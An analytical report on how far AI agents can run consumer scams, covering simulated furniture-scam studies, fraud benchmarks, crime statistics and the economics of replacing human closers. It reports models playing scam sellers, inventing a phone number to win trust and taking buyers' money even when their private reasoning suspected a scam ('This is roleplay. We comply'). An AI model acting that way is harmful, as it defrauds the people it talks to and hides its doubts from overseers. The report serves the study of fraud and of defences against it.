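| Cautious | Also one reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 233 of 253 (92%) |
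| Guarded | An account, and a sign of a traceable person, such as a full name or phone number | 50 of 236 (21%) |

The cautious buyer paid slightly more often than the credulous one. But Squire had told the cautious buyer that a split payment would be reassuring enough, and had told the seller to offer one to anyone who hesitated. Because these instructions matched, the 92% shows little about whether a model can persuade a careful person.

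The guarded buyer was a harder test because the seller's instructions contained no full name or phone number. A seller could satisfy this buyer only by making something up. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM did so and received 46 of the 50 payments. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in all 16. Nemotron and Qwen mostly kept to their terms until the buyer left.

The 61% therefore depends heavily on Squire's choice of buyers. Counting refusals, the three easier buyers paid in 76% of their conversations and the guarded buyer in 17%, so a different mix could have produced any figure in between.

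### Sellers that suspected a scam

Models can generally recognize scams. In *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, Squire gave ChatGPT and Gemini everyday questions containing several warning signs, and the models flagged the scam about 95% of the time. That test measured whether an assistant would warn a potential victim, whereas the model in the furniture study was working for the seller.

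Squire searched the sellers' messages and private reasoning for signs that they had recognised the scam, and found such signs in 472 conversations. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these, and the seller took it in the other 133. Sonnet accounted for 65 of the 133, Kimi for 29 and Opus for 25. In all but three, the seller's suspicion appeared only in the private reasoning, so the buyer saw nothing unusual.

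In the conversations that the models played, the buyer paid 48% of the time when the seller had recognised the scam, compared with 85% when the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign that it had.

The sellers that went ahead justified the sale in different ways. Sonnet reasoned in one conversation that the sale seemed legitimate and that "I do intend to deliver". DeepSeek's reasoning in another was "This is roleplay. We comply." Squire concludes that the models were judging their own honesty instead of the risk to the buyer.

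Squire also writes that the seller "knew it was scamming" in these 133 cases, which seems too strong. The label covered passing doubts about whether the arrangement might be a scam, and the Sonnet seller quoted above decided that it wasn't. The instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist, and they gave the seller a delivery area, so a model could plausibly have interpreted the role as a pushy but honest seller.

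The 133 cases are good evidence that suspicion often fails to stop a model, but weaker evidence that models will knowingly steal. A real buyer would lose the same amount either way. The count of 133 may be too low, because GPT's reasoning was hidden and none of its 90 payments could be checked. On the dating apps, Claude likewise sometimes noted harm to users but stayed in persona.

### Why refusal rates mislead

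Buyers paid Opus in 25 of 120 conversations, Sonnet in 78 and GPT in 90. Most of the difference came from concessions, in which the seller stayed in the conversation but agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until the furniture arrived. Opus conceded in 88 conversations, and in half of those it openly said it was dropping the script. A test that counted only refusals and warnings would score the three models nearly the same, because Opus had 7 and Sonnet and GPT had none.

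GPT took money in all 90 conversations with the easier buyers and conceded only to the guarded buyer, in 29 of 30 conversations. Squire counts these concessions as a safety behaviour because the buyer lost nothing. They could equally be bargaining, since a seller who only wanted the money might also offer better terms to a customer who was about to leave.

Counting warnings can also make a model look safer than it is. In four conversations, Muse warned the buyer and then went back to selling, and in three of these the buyer paid. One Muse buyer dismissed the seller's warning as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's behaviour, and paid after the seller offered the split payment. A human buyer would be unlikely to ignore a warning for that reason.

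Squire recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money. That would also better show how useful a model would be in a real scam, because the person running the scam gains nothing from an AI seller that never refuses but keeps agreeing to be paid only on delivery.

### What the conversations cost

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents for each of the 737 payments. Grading the transcripts with a separate model cost up to $15.39 more, which brought the total to at most $33.51, or about 4.5 cents per payment.

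A scammer would not need grading and would pay for only the seller's half of each conversation. The choice of model affects the cost per payment more than either adjustment. DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM together brought in 387 payments, over half the total, for at most $1.20, or about 0.3 cents per payment. Opus cost about 13 cents per payment because it was rarely paid.

If real buyers paid less often than the simulated ones, the cost per payment would rise, so the cost per conversation is more useful. It is low enough that a scam's profitability would depend mostly on other things.

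### Much lower success in other tests

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated many more conversations than Squire and found a much lower success rate. They paired eight models in every combination and had them act out ten kinds of fraud, including fake investments and romance scams, in English and Chinese. Across 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns, the scam succeeded in 5.4% of the English ones and 4.1% of the Chinese ones. The victim identified the scam in about a third of the English conversations and a slightly larger share of the Chinese ones.

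The gap between about 5% and 61% is probably due largely to the victims' instructions. Squire told every buyer to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. Yuan and colleagues described the victim only briefly, as an ordinary person such as an online shopper checking on an order. The frauds also differed, and a modest delivery fee arouses less suspicion than a request for a verification code. Yuan and colleagues also used older models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

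The two studies also had different results for GPT. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because they consistently refused at the first turn, whereas the newer GPT model in Squire's study took part in all 120 conversations. The scenarios, instructions and model versions all differed, so one scenario can't establish how willing a model is in general to take part in scams. *DecepEval* (2026) supports this caution. Some of the nine models it tested rarely deceived under neutral conditions but became much more deceptive when given an incentive, which could reverse the models' ranking.

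In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how willing fourteen models were to answer a would-be criminal's questions about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. A grading model scored 20,088 responses from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost unaided). Of these, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning the response included material ready for immediate use. The share scoring 4 or more was 22.5% for two open-weight models without their usual safeguards.

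These results are compatible with Squire's, because Mai and colleagues measured help given to a human criminal and included no simulated victim. A syndicate with working scripts needs someone to hold the conversations rather than advice about fraud, and a model that gives poor criminal advice might still do that well. The institute's test also covered only text, and because it used a fixed list of questions, it couldn't show what a persistent criminal might get by adapting to the answers.

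### When one model plays both sides

Squire's design makes it hard to tell a persuasive seller from a gullible buyer, because the same model played both. Yuan and colleagues found that models differed widely both as scammers and as victims. In their English conversations, Alibaba's Qwen-Max fell for 16.5% of scams, while DeepSeek-R1 fell for 0.8%. The scammers' success rates ranged from 0.4% to 14.5%. Qwen-Max was both the most gullible victim and the least successful scammer, so pairing it only with itself could have hidden how weak it was as a scammer.

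Newer models also differ as buyers. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) had AI agents spend money on a user's behalf, and 26 of its tasks involved dishonest sellers. Opus 5.5 completed 96% of these tasks and Sonnet 5.5 completed 27%. The Opus seller may therefore have been paid so rarely in the furniture study partly because Opus was also a warier buyer. This was probably a small part of the reason, since the Opus seller often abandoned the scam of its own accord in the transcripts.

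GPT-6.1 Sol completed all 26 of those tasks, but a version of the same model paid the seller in all 90 conversations in which it played an easier buyer. The persona instructions seem to have outweighed the caution the model showed when spending a user's money. MakeMePay avoids this problem by using the same victim model for every con artist, and Squire suggests doing the same in future tests.

### How model buyers differ from people

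Even a fixed buyer would still be a model, which may not behave as a person would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in airline and retail service chats, then compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The models were "excessively cooperative", which made the customer service agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

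Those people were also acting, because the researchers had told them what to want. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real decisions from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then classified both the real message and the simulated one.

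Simulated buyers showed almost the same level of interest in their messages as real buyers, but simulated non-buyers showed much too much interest. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers, who also spent nearly twice as many messages weighing up the offer. Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested did little to fix this, because it made the simulated buyers too reluctant.

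The simulated customers did not invent purchases, so Chen's result can't be used to convert Squire's 61% into a rate for real people. It does suggest that model buyers stay in conversations that real people would leave, which gives the seller more chances to persuade them. This fits the furniture study, where no buyer walked away in the 768 conversations with the three easier buyers. Squire also told the buyers that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more compliant. Squire warns against treating their payment rates as comparable to those of real people. Trials with human participants, such as the week-long chats run by Gressel and colleagues, avoid this problem.

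### The work outside the conversation

The furniture study began with the buyer's first message and ended when the buyer announced a payment. The seller did not have to create a marketplace account, keep a listing online or attract a buyer, and Squire supplied the names of the payment accounts. Within the six-stage pipeline, the study covers conversation and the request for a single small payment. It leaves out targeting, deployment and cash-out, as well as the repeated demands that bring in most of the money in investment scams.

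A more complete simulation could include some of this work. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a marketplace of 100 AI agents for 30 simulated days and records who owns each item and what each agent has agreed to do. With a similar record, Squire could have told the seller in the furniture study whether it had any furniture, and checked whether it tried to deliver. But a simulated marketplace can only test a scammer against the account checks and bans its designers build in, while a real platform can change its defences after every scam it catches.

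## Crime statistics, surveys and case counts

Crime statistics record frauds against real people, which simulations can't do, but they can't show whether frauds run by AI agents are growing. In Britain, the number of fraud reports that mention AI rose nearly fivefold in a year. However, the official counts put a faked celebrity video in the same category as an agent that ran the whole conversation.

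### British reports that name AI

The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud, analyse the reports that victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland send to the national service, Report Fraud. In the 2025-26 financial year, victims named AI as a factor in 956 reports, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses in such cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

Going from 193 to 956 is an increase of 395%. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, quotes a figure of 370% from the full assessment, which presumably uses a slightly different count.

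Both percentages start from a small base. Action Fraud, the service that Report Fraud replaced, recorded 299,046 fraud offences in the year to March 2025, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office. The 193 reports naming AI were about 0.06% of that total. If the total stayed the same the next year, that year's 956 reports would be about 0.3%. Victims lost £879.8 million to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), and the £9.6 million is about 1% of that.

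The AI use that victims noticed seems to have been mostly generated content. The police count reports involving AI-generated videos, cloned voices, manipulated images, fake websites and chatbots. Investment fraud made up the largest share, and victims commonly described videos of public figures endorsing an investment. One victim invested after seeing a celebrity in such a video, then saw false profits on a trading platform and was pressured to invest more. The police count that report as AI-enabled whether a person or a model applied the pressure.

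In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, warned that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400%. Investment Week reported the warning under the headline *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). The size of the increase suggests that this is the police figure again. If so, it covers reports of every kind of fraud, and the headline is wrong to limit it to investment scams.

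### The FBI's first count

The American figures are much larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there are no comparable figures for those years.

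The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a complaint about a fake investment advertised as an "AI trading bot", even if people wrote every message, and a complaint from someone who only suspected a deepfake.

The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $39,900, nearly double the $20,699 average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles a scammer's takings, because investment fraud, which causes very large losses, accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. Comparing investment complaints with each other leaves a much smaller gap:

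- AI-related: $632.0 million ÷ 4,356 complaints ≈ $145,000 each.
- All: $8,648.6 million ÷ 72,984 complaints ≈ $118,500 each.

Even that 22% difference may have little to do with AI, since people who lose more may write longer complaints and look harder for an explanation. The rows in the breakdown by crime type also add up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints, which leaves about 8,900 without a listed type.

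A conversational agent would be most useful in romance scams, yet only 626 of 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud (2.7%) mentioned AI. This category also includes "distress" scams, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a victim's relative for one phone call rather than automate weeks of courtship. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. This is plausible, given how well models pass for people in text. But the gap would look the same if scammers had used no AI in most of the other cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

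The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate is built on the FBI's data, so it is not independent evidence of a much larger problem. The federation's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by that factor ($893 million × 7.1 ≈ $6.3 billion), so its figure relies on the same loose definition.

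### INTERPOL's evidence on agents

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) makes a stronger claim than either police force. One of its key findings is that agentic AI "can autonomously plan and execute fraud campaigns from start to finish". It supports this with a single example, Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. The steps it lists include harvesting credentials, infiltrating systems, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. These are steps in a computer break-in followed by blackmail, like the intrusion in which Claude suggested how much to demand, and none of them involves gaining a stranger's trust or persuading them to make a bank transfer.

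The assessment also estimates that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, citing a report on cryptocurrency scams by the analysis firm Chainalysis. In its press release, INTERPOL (2026) dropped the word "estimated" and stated the ratio as a fact about fraud in general. Even within cryptocurrency, a difference in profit wouldn't show that AI caused it, because groups that already make more money can afford more tools.

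INTERPOL's own data measure police activity. Member countries issued 54% more fraud-related alerts through INTERPOL in 2025 than in 2024. More fraud or closer cooperation between police forces could have caused the increase.

### Counts from companies that sell defences

Companies that sell fraud defences publish far higher figures. These may be right, but the companies benefit when customers believe the threat is growing, which is a reason to check what the figures count. Feedzai's *More than 50% of fraud involves the use of artificial intelligence*, for example, gives a share more than 20 times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. The two figures could both be roughly right if "involves" includes phishing emails polished by a chatbot, because few victims would notice the chatbot's role. Feedzai also helped produce the estimate behind INTERPOL's figure of $442 billion for global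 fraud losses in 2025, so figures published by a police organisation can also come partly from a seller.

BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, surveyed 1,440 professionals and found that 80% of organisations reported an attack by an AI agent. This is the only one of these figures specifically about agents. But it is a share of organisations, so an organisation targeted by one agent all year counts as much as one targeted by thousands.

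Some arithmetic shows how little the 80% reveals about the share of attacks. Suppose each organisation faces 10,000 fraud attempts a year, and each attempt has the same independent chance q of coming from an agent. The chance that an organisation meets at least one agent is

1 − (1 − q)^10,000.

This equals 80% when q is about 0.00016, or one attempt in 6,200. The figure of 10,000 attempts is invented, and large banks may face many more, which would make q even smaller. The survey result could therefore hold even if almost all fraud attempts came from people or ordinary scripts.

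Respondents also have to recognise an agent. To a bank, an agent filling in account applications can look much like a conventional program. Even if respondents identify agents correctly, an attack on a bank's application form is not evidence that agents can persuade customers to send money.

Incode, which sells identity checks, has a catalogue of fraud cases and claims that "nine in ten" fit automation by agents. The figure counts incidents in categories that an agent could run, whether or not one did, so it does not measure how much fraud agents have carried out. It would include a romance scam in which a trafficked worker typed every message.

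OpenAI's cases show how far the share of scams that could be automated can exceed the share that agents run end to end. Date Bait, False Witness, Wrong Number and the Poipet network all relied mainly on text conversations, so a classifier based only on the type of scam would probably label all four automatable. But people worked on individual victims in every case, so none was run end to end. Incode's figure may still be a useful estimate of how much fraud is exposed to automation, provided its judgement of what agents can do is sound.

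Catalogues also depend on the news stories they collect. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor lists "£1.28 billion in UK fraud" under AI-driven fraud (OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026)). According to Eastern Eye, the banking association UK Finance gave the same figure as its total for fraud of every kind in 2025. UK Finance's case numbers refer to defrauded cards or accounts rather than victims, so one person can appear several times (UK Finance (2026)).

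| Source | Figure | What it counts | What could raise it without more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of London Police | 956 | Reports in which victims named AI | Victims becoming more aware of AI |
| FBI | 22,364 | Complaints that refer to AI | More scams that advertise AI products |
| INTERPOL | Up 54% | Police alerts about fraud | Closer police cooperation |
| BioCatch | 80% | Organisations reporting an attack by an agent | More attacks of all kinds |
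| Incode | Nine in ten | Incidents of a type an agent could run | More romance scams run by people |

### How reports can rise while AI use stays flat

Three things determine how many reports name AI, besides the total number of reports N. They are the share of frauds that really used AI (a), the share of those victims who noticed and said so (r), and the share of other victims who named AI wrongly (f):

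reports naming AI = N × [a × r + (1 − a) × f].

If N is 300,000, close to the British total, and AI played a part in 1% of frauds in both years, there were 3,000 frauds involving AI each year. If no one named AI wrongly and the share of these victims who noticed it rose from 6.4% to 31.9%, greater awareness alone would raise the count from about 190 to about 960. Mistakes could also produce a similar increase. If no fraud used AI but 0.3% of victims blamed it, there would be 900 reports.

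These values are invented, and AI use probably did rise. But such a small count can't show which explanation is right, and there is evidence that reporting habits are changing. Police partly attributed a 29% rise in romance fraud reports in 2025 to victims' greater awareness and confidence, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). Investment fraud reports rose by 31%, and the City of London Police say that more fraud was not the only reason. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, so reports from the last four months of the financial year came through a new service.

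Victims can't reliably report whether a scam was automated. In the WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues, participants spent a week trusting an AI partner. Most could identify it once they knew an AI was involved, but real victims don't get that hint.

Sometimes a fraud involves AI that the fraudsters don't operate. RUSI describes fraudsters who copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand whose own site had closed. ChatGPT then included some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. A customer who lost money that way could truthfully name AI as a factor in the fraud, although the fraudsters might have built the sites without it.

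Overall losses don't show whether agents now run fraud end to end, either. If agents had removed the need for workers, scammers could contact far more people, and losses might climb everywhere. Reported losses in the US rose by 26% in 2025. UK Finance's total rose by only 4%, and the number of cases recorded by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, rose by 6%, according to Sims's *Fraud cases hit record high as criminals adapt and scale*. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion, 7.8% more than in 2024 but 29.7% below the peak of 2022, according to the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator. Scammers can use the same models against all three countries, so the differences probably have more to do with local defences, reporting and the choice of targets than with the models. Better defences could also hide a real increase in automated attempts.

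### A better question for victims

One question, put to every victim in the same words each year, would help more than another count of reports that mention AI:

*When the scammer asked you for money, were you dealing with a person, an automated system, or can't you tell? What makes you think so?*

This question would distinguish cases where an AI agent asked for the payment from those involving a faked advert or a shopping assistant's bad advice. It also covers the stage at which most known operations hand the victim to a human worker. Many respondents would answer "can't tell", which would be useful because it would show how little the other answers can be relied on.

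No question can make victims know who wrote to them, but investigators could estimate how often they are wrong. When police seize a group's computers, or an AI company has the logs, they could compare victims' answers with the record of who sent the messages. That would give r and f. If p is the share of all victims who answer "an automated system", rearranging the earlier formula gives the true share:

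a = (p − f) ÷ (r − f).

Suppose 10% of victims say they dealt with a machine, and seized records show that 40% of those who did deal with one recognised it, while 5% of the others wrongly thought they had. The true share would be (10% − 5%) ÷ (40% − 5%), or about 14%. The method fails if victims can barely tell the difference, because the two rates are then almost equal and a small error in either changes the result greatly. It also assumes that the groups police catch fool their victims about as well as the groups they don't.

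## When removing the last human worker pays

A boss would use an AI agent capable of running a whole scam only if it earned more than the staff it replaced. Whether it is profitable to replace the worker who asks the victim for money depends on how often a person succeeds where the agent would fail, and on how much each payment is worth. Scams for small sums would therefore probably lose that worker first.

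### Profit from one target

The expected profit from one target is

profit = p × S − (R + M + W),

where p is the chance that the target pays, S is the sum the group keeps after cash-out, R is the cost of reaching the target, M is the cost of running the model and W is the cost of paying workers.

Suppose an agent has done all the talking so far, and someone now has to ask for money. The boss can let the agent ask, or pass the target to a closer, a worker who specialises in getting people to pay. The group has already paid to reach the target, so that cost no longer affects the choice. If the closer succeeds with probability p_h and the agent with probability p_a, and the closer costs L more per target than the agent, keeping the closer pays when

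(p_h − p_a) × S > L.

The closer therefore has to raise the chance of payment by more than L ÷ S, where L includes the time spent on targets who never pay.

The two cases below are illustrative. Only the $70 delivery fee comes from a source, the furniture scam that Squire simulated.

| | Romance-baiting | Delivery-fee scam |
|---|---|---|
| Victim pays | $50,000 | $70 |
| Group keeps 70% after cash-out | $35,000 | $49 |
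| Closer's extra cost per target | $200 | $2 |
| Gain that justifies the closer | 0.57 percentage points | 4.1 percentage points |

If the agent gets money from 10% of targets, the romance-baiting group would earn more by keeping a human closer who gets it from 10.6%. The delivery-fee group would earn more with a closer only if the rate rose above 14%. If buyers paid half the fee up front, the group would keep $24.50, and the closer would have to raise the rate by more than 8 percentage points.

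The rule assumes that the closer and the agent bring in equal payments. A skilled closer may also get more from each victim, which would make large scams even harder to automate. If both succeed with 10% of targets, but each payment to the romance-baiting closer leaves the group with $2,000 more, the closer is still worth an extra $200 per target.

Trying out an agent is also much riskier when the sums are large. Suppose a boss tests one on 1,000 targets and it does 5 points worse than the closer. After subtracting the saved labour, the test costs the romance-baiting group $1.55 million and the delivery-fee group $450.

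Removing the closer saves at most $2 per target in the small delivery-fee scam and $200 in the large romance-baiting scam. An agent that cost $20,000 to set up would need at least 10,000 delivery-fee targets to pay for itself, but might need only 100 romance-baiting targets. Small scams are therefore likely to automate first only if the software is cheap or the group has very many targets.

### How the documented cases compare

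The dating-app network fits the prediction, since its payments were small and it could spread its software costs over thousands of users. Its gig workers dealt mainly with doubtful users, for whom a person probably made the most difference. The compounds fit too, because their senior staff handle the large investments. Date Bait, in which people demanded sums such as $1,200, falls in between.

We can't separate the effect of the payment's size from the effect of how the group collected it in these cases, because the dating apps billed users automatically. A better test would be an agent that persuades strangers to pay a small one-off fee, but none of the companies' cases described earlier includes such an agent.

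*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also found, using evidence from cybercrime forums, that low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes often earned so little per attempt that they needed automation to be profitable even before language models. Their operators now use the models to increase volume, often earning only a few hundred dollars a week. But some of these schemes still take considerable human work, such as keeping mass-produced blogs from ranking poorly in search results.

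The rule also applies to human help earlier in a scam. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) also reports the spear-phishing trial described above, in which the click rate was only two percentage points higher with human help. Even if that difference is real, paying someone 50 cents to check each email is worthwhile only if a click is worth more than $25.

Having an agent finish the scam also risks triggering a hosted model's safeguards, which Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) gives as another reason for a person to take over at the end. A ban could end every conversation on the account, so the expected loss from a ban counts against using the agent.

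### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

The cost of conversation also affects whom scammers try to attract. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why so many scam emails told a story most people recognised as a scam. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named other West African countries.

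Herley argued that an absurd story saves the scammer labour. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. People who answer and later back out take up the scammer's time and bring in no money. The absurd story puts most of them off at the start, leaving a small group who are more likely to pay.

In Herley's model, a fraction d of the population will pay if the scammer pursues them. Each of them yields a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else loses C. Pursuing everyone makes money when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

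d > C ÷ (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost. When conversation is the only cost, G + C equals the sum kept, S, so the condition becomes d > C ÷ S, which has the same form as the rule for keeping a closer.

A scammer who can't profitably pursue everyone has to choose targets, which gets harder as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the scammer can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy then reaches about 82% of the people who would pay if they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% if they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts actual victims about 24-fold.

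Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails made money. Newcomers with few resources may send the Nigerian story because it is cheap and familiar, while a smaller number of more plausible emails may do better. How often scammers send an email doesn't show how well it works, so this is a good objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but it doesn't affect the calculation of when a conversation is worth having.

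### When a conversation costs two cents

If each conversation takes $2 of labour and the scammer keeps $49 from each payment, the scam breaks even only if at least one in 25 people who reply pays. If an agent holds the conversation for 2 cents, one in 2,450 is enough. The 2-cent figure is illustrative, but it is close to the cost of Squire's simulation, about 2.5 cents per payment.

At that price, scammers have little reason to put sceptical people off. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), Schneier and Raghavan drew this conclusion from Herley's argument. They expected chatbots to widen the pool of victims, because far more people could fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a story about a Nigerian king. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar point about people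 who feel safe because they can recognise a crude scam. Cheaper conversation could expose them to more elaborate ones.

Cheaper conversations would also let scammers afford scams that rarely succeed. Herley describes a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000. That budget pays for 500 attempts, and there is a 60% chance that all of them fail. At 2 cents per attempt, it would pay for 500,000. If the scammer could find that many people to talk to, the expected number of successes at the same rate would be about 500.

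Filtering would still matter wherever a closer is expensive, but the agent could do it by talking to everyone who replies and passing on only the most promising. Herley pointed out that scammers need many examples of victims to learn how to recognise one, which is difficult when victims are rare. An agent holding thousands of conversations might ease this problem by collecting examples faster.

Cheaper agents could therefore increase the demand for senior closers. If automated chat brought ten times as many people to the point of payment, a romance-baiting boss might dismiss most of the chat workers and hire more closers. The group could then have far fewer people working on scams without being any nearer to running them entirely with AI agents.

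### What cheaper models don't make cheaper

Scammers also pay for things that Squire's simulation left out, such as accounts, adverts, phone numbers and ways to move the money. A model can write an advert, but it doesn't lower the price of showing it to people.

The cost of payment accounts matters more for small scams. Suppose an account costs $100 and the bank closes it after ten payments. That adds $10 to the cost of each payment, about 20% of the $49 kept in the delivery-fee case but only 0.03% of the $35,000 kept in romance-baiting. So the scams that can most easily do without a closer are also the easiest to make unprofitable by closing accounts sooner.

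Large payments create more work after the victim has paid. Criminals often pass stolen money through mules, who let it move through their bank accounts, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Herley points out that thieves who steal millions of passwords still have to recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. A launderer who costs $500 is worth employing if they save more than 1% of a $50,000 payment. The last human worker in a romance-baiting operation may be the launderer rather than the closer.

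*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when mule accounts are scarce. In the simulation, some of the scammer's contacts are baiting agents, AI systems that pose as victims to learn where the scammer wants the money sent. The scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and loses an account whenever a baiting agent obtains its details.

Every simulated campaign ended when the mule accounts ran out. Making contact eight times faster only used them up sooner, but after about the same number of conversations. When Satyam and colleagues instead cut the scammer's conversation costs to an eighth, profit per conversation rose from 29.3 to 40.1 in the model's units. But the scammer also stayed longer in conversations with baiting agents and gave away accounts faster, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying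 profit per conversation by the number of conversations gives a total profit of about 22,200 before the change and 21,800 after.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. The scammer can't buy new mule accounts, and in the baseline about 30% of contacts are baiting agents, which is probably far more than real scammers meet. When the number of contacts rose eightfold and the number of baiting agents stayed the same, the scammer's total profit rose about sevenfold. The simulation is evidence that a shortage of accounts can cancel out savings on conversation, but it is weaker evidence that this happens today.

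### BCG's estimate

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks, expects full automation to cut costs far more. BCG estimates in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* (Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues, 2026) that the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90% or more, and that successful activity could at least double.

The estimate applies only once agents can run scams from start to finish without people. Wesselink and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that models could not quite do this yet. They assume that open models will catch up with the leading ones within six to 12 months and that criminals will easily remove the safeguards. The assumption about open models has some support. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics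 card trail the leading models by a year or less.

The 90% figure is harder to assess because the article gives no breakdown of costs. If accounts, adverts and laundering make up more than 10% of a group's costs and get no cheaper, even free labour and free models can't cut the total by 90%. In the illustrative romance-baiting case, launderers take $15,000 of each $50,000 payment, and closers cost about $2,000 per payment if one target in ten pays. Replacing the closers with a free agent would cut the combined $17,000 by only about 12%. BCG may not count the launderers' share as a running cost, but a syndicate would have to count it when deciding what to automate.

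BCG's two figures also imply that something other than running costs would hold scammers back. With costs down 90%, the same budget would pay for ten times as many attempts, yet BCG's minimum estimate is that successes would only double. Better bank defences, a shortage of mules or a lack of new people to deceive could each explain the difference. Wesselink and colleagues don't show how they reached either number.

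### How much falling model prices matter

Models have quickly become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than 5-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance.

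Another 13-fold fall in the agent's price would barely change the decision about whether to keep a human closer. If the $2 is the closer's full wage and the agent costs 2 cents, the closer must add 4.04 percentage points in the delivery-fee case, rising to 4.08 if the agent's price falls to a thirteenth of that. An agent that got more people to pay would change the decision. Falling prices help with this, because a group could soon afford a model as capable as today's most expensive one. But *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the trend may not hold for persuasion.

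The trend casts doubt on what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that compounds still employed people because trafficked labour cost less than the models. Even if a suitable model had cost ten times as much as the workers at the time, a 13-fold fall in price over one year would have made it cheaper, yet scam bosses were still recruiting in late 2026. They may have doubted that agents would bring in as much money.

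### Trying to make conversation expensive again

Herley suggested that defenders could waste scammers' effort by adding plausible targets who would never pay. This works well against people because their time is expensive, but a fake victim who costs a human scammer $2 of labour might cost an agent 2 cents.

*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes TokenTrap, a system designed to raise that cost by giving the agent pointless work. It prompts the agent to write a demanding mathematical program, find fatal flaws in the result and start again. Language models process text in units called tokens, and they cost more to run as the number of tokens rises. Over 50 rounds, TokenTrap made a single agent process about 1.33 million tokens, 2,487 times as many as one ordinary reply. For two kinds of multi-agent system, the increases were 1,616-fold and 568-fold.

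Most of the increase came from continuing for 50 rounds. A generic request to keep going, repeated 50 times, used about 1.3 million tokens in each case. TokenTrap used only 2% more tokens than this against the single agent, and 33% and 77% fewer against the multi-agent systems.

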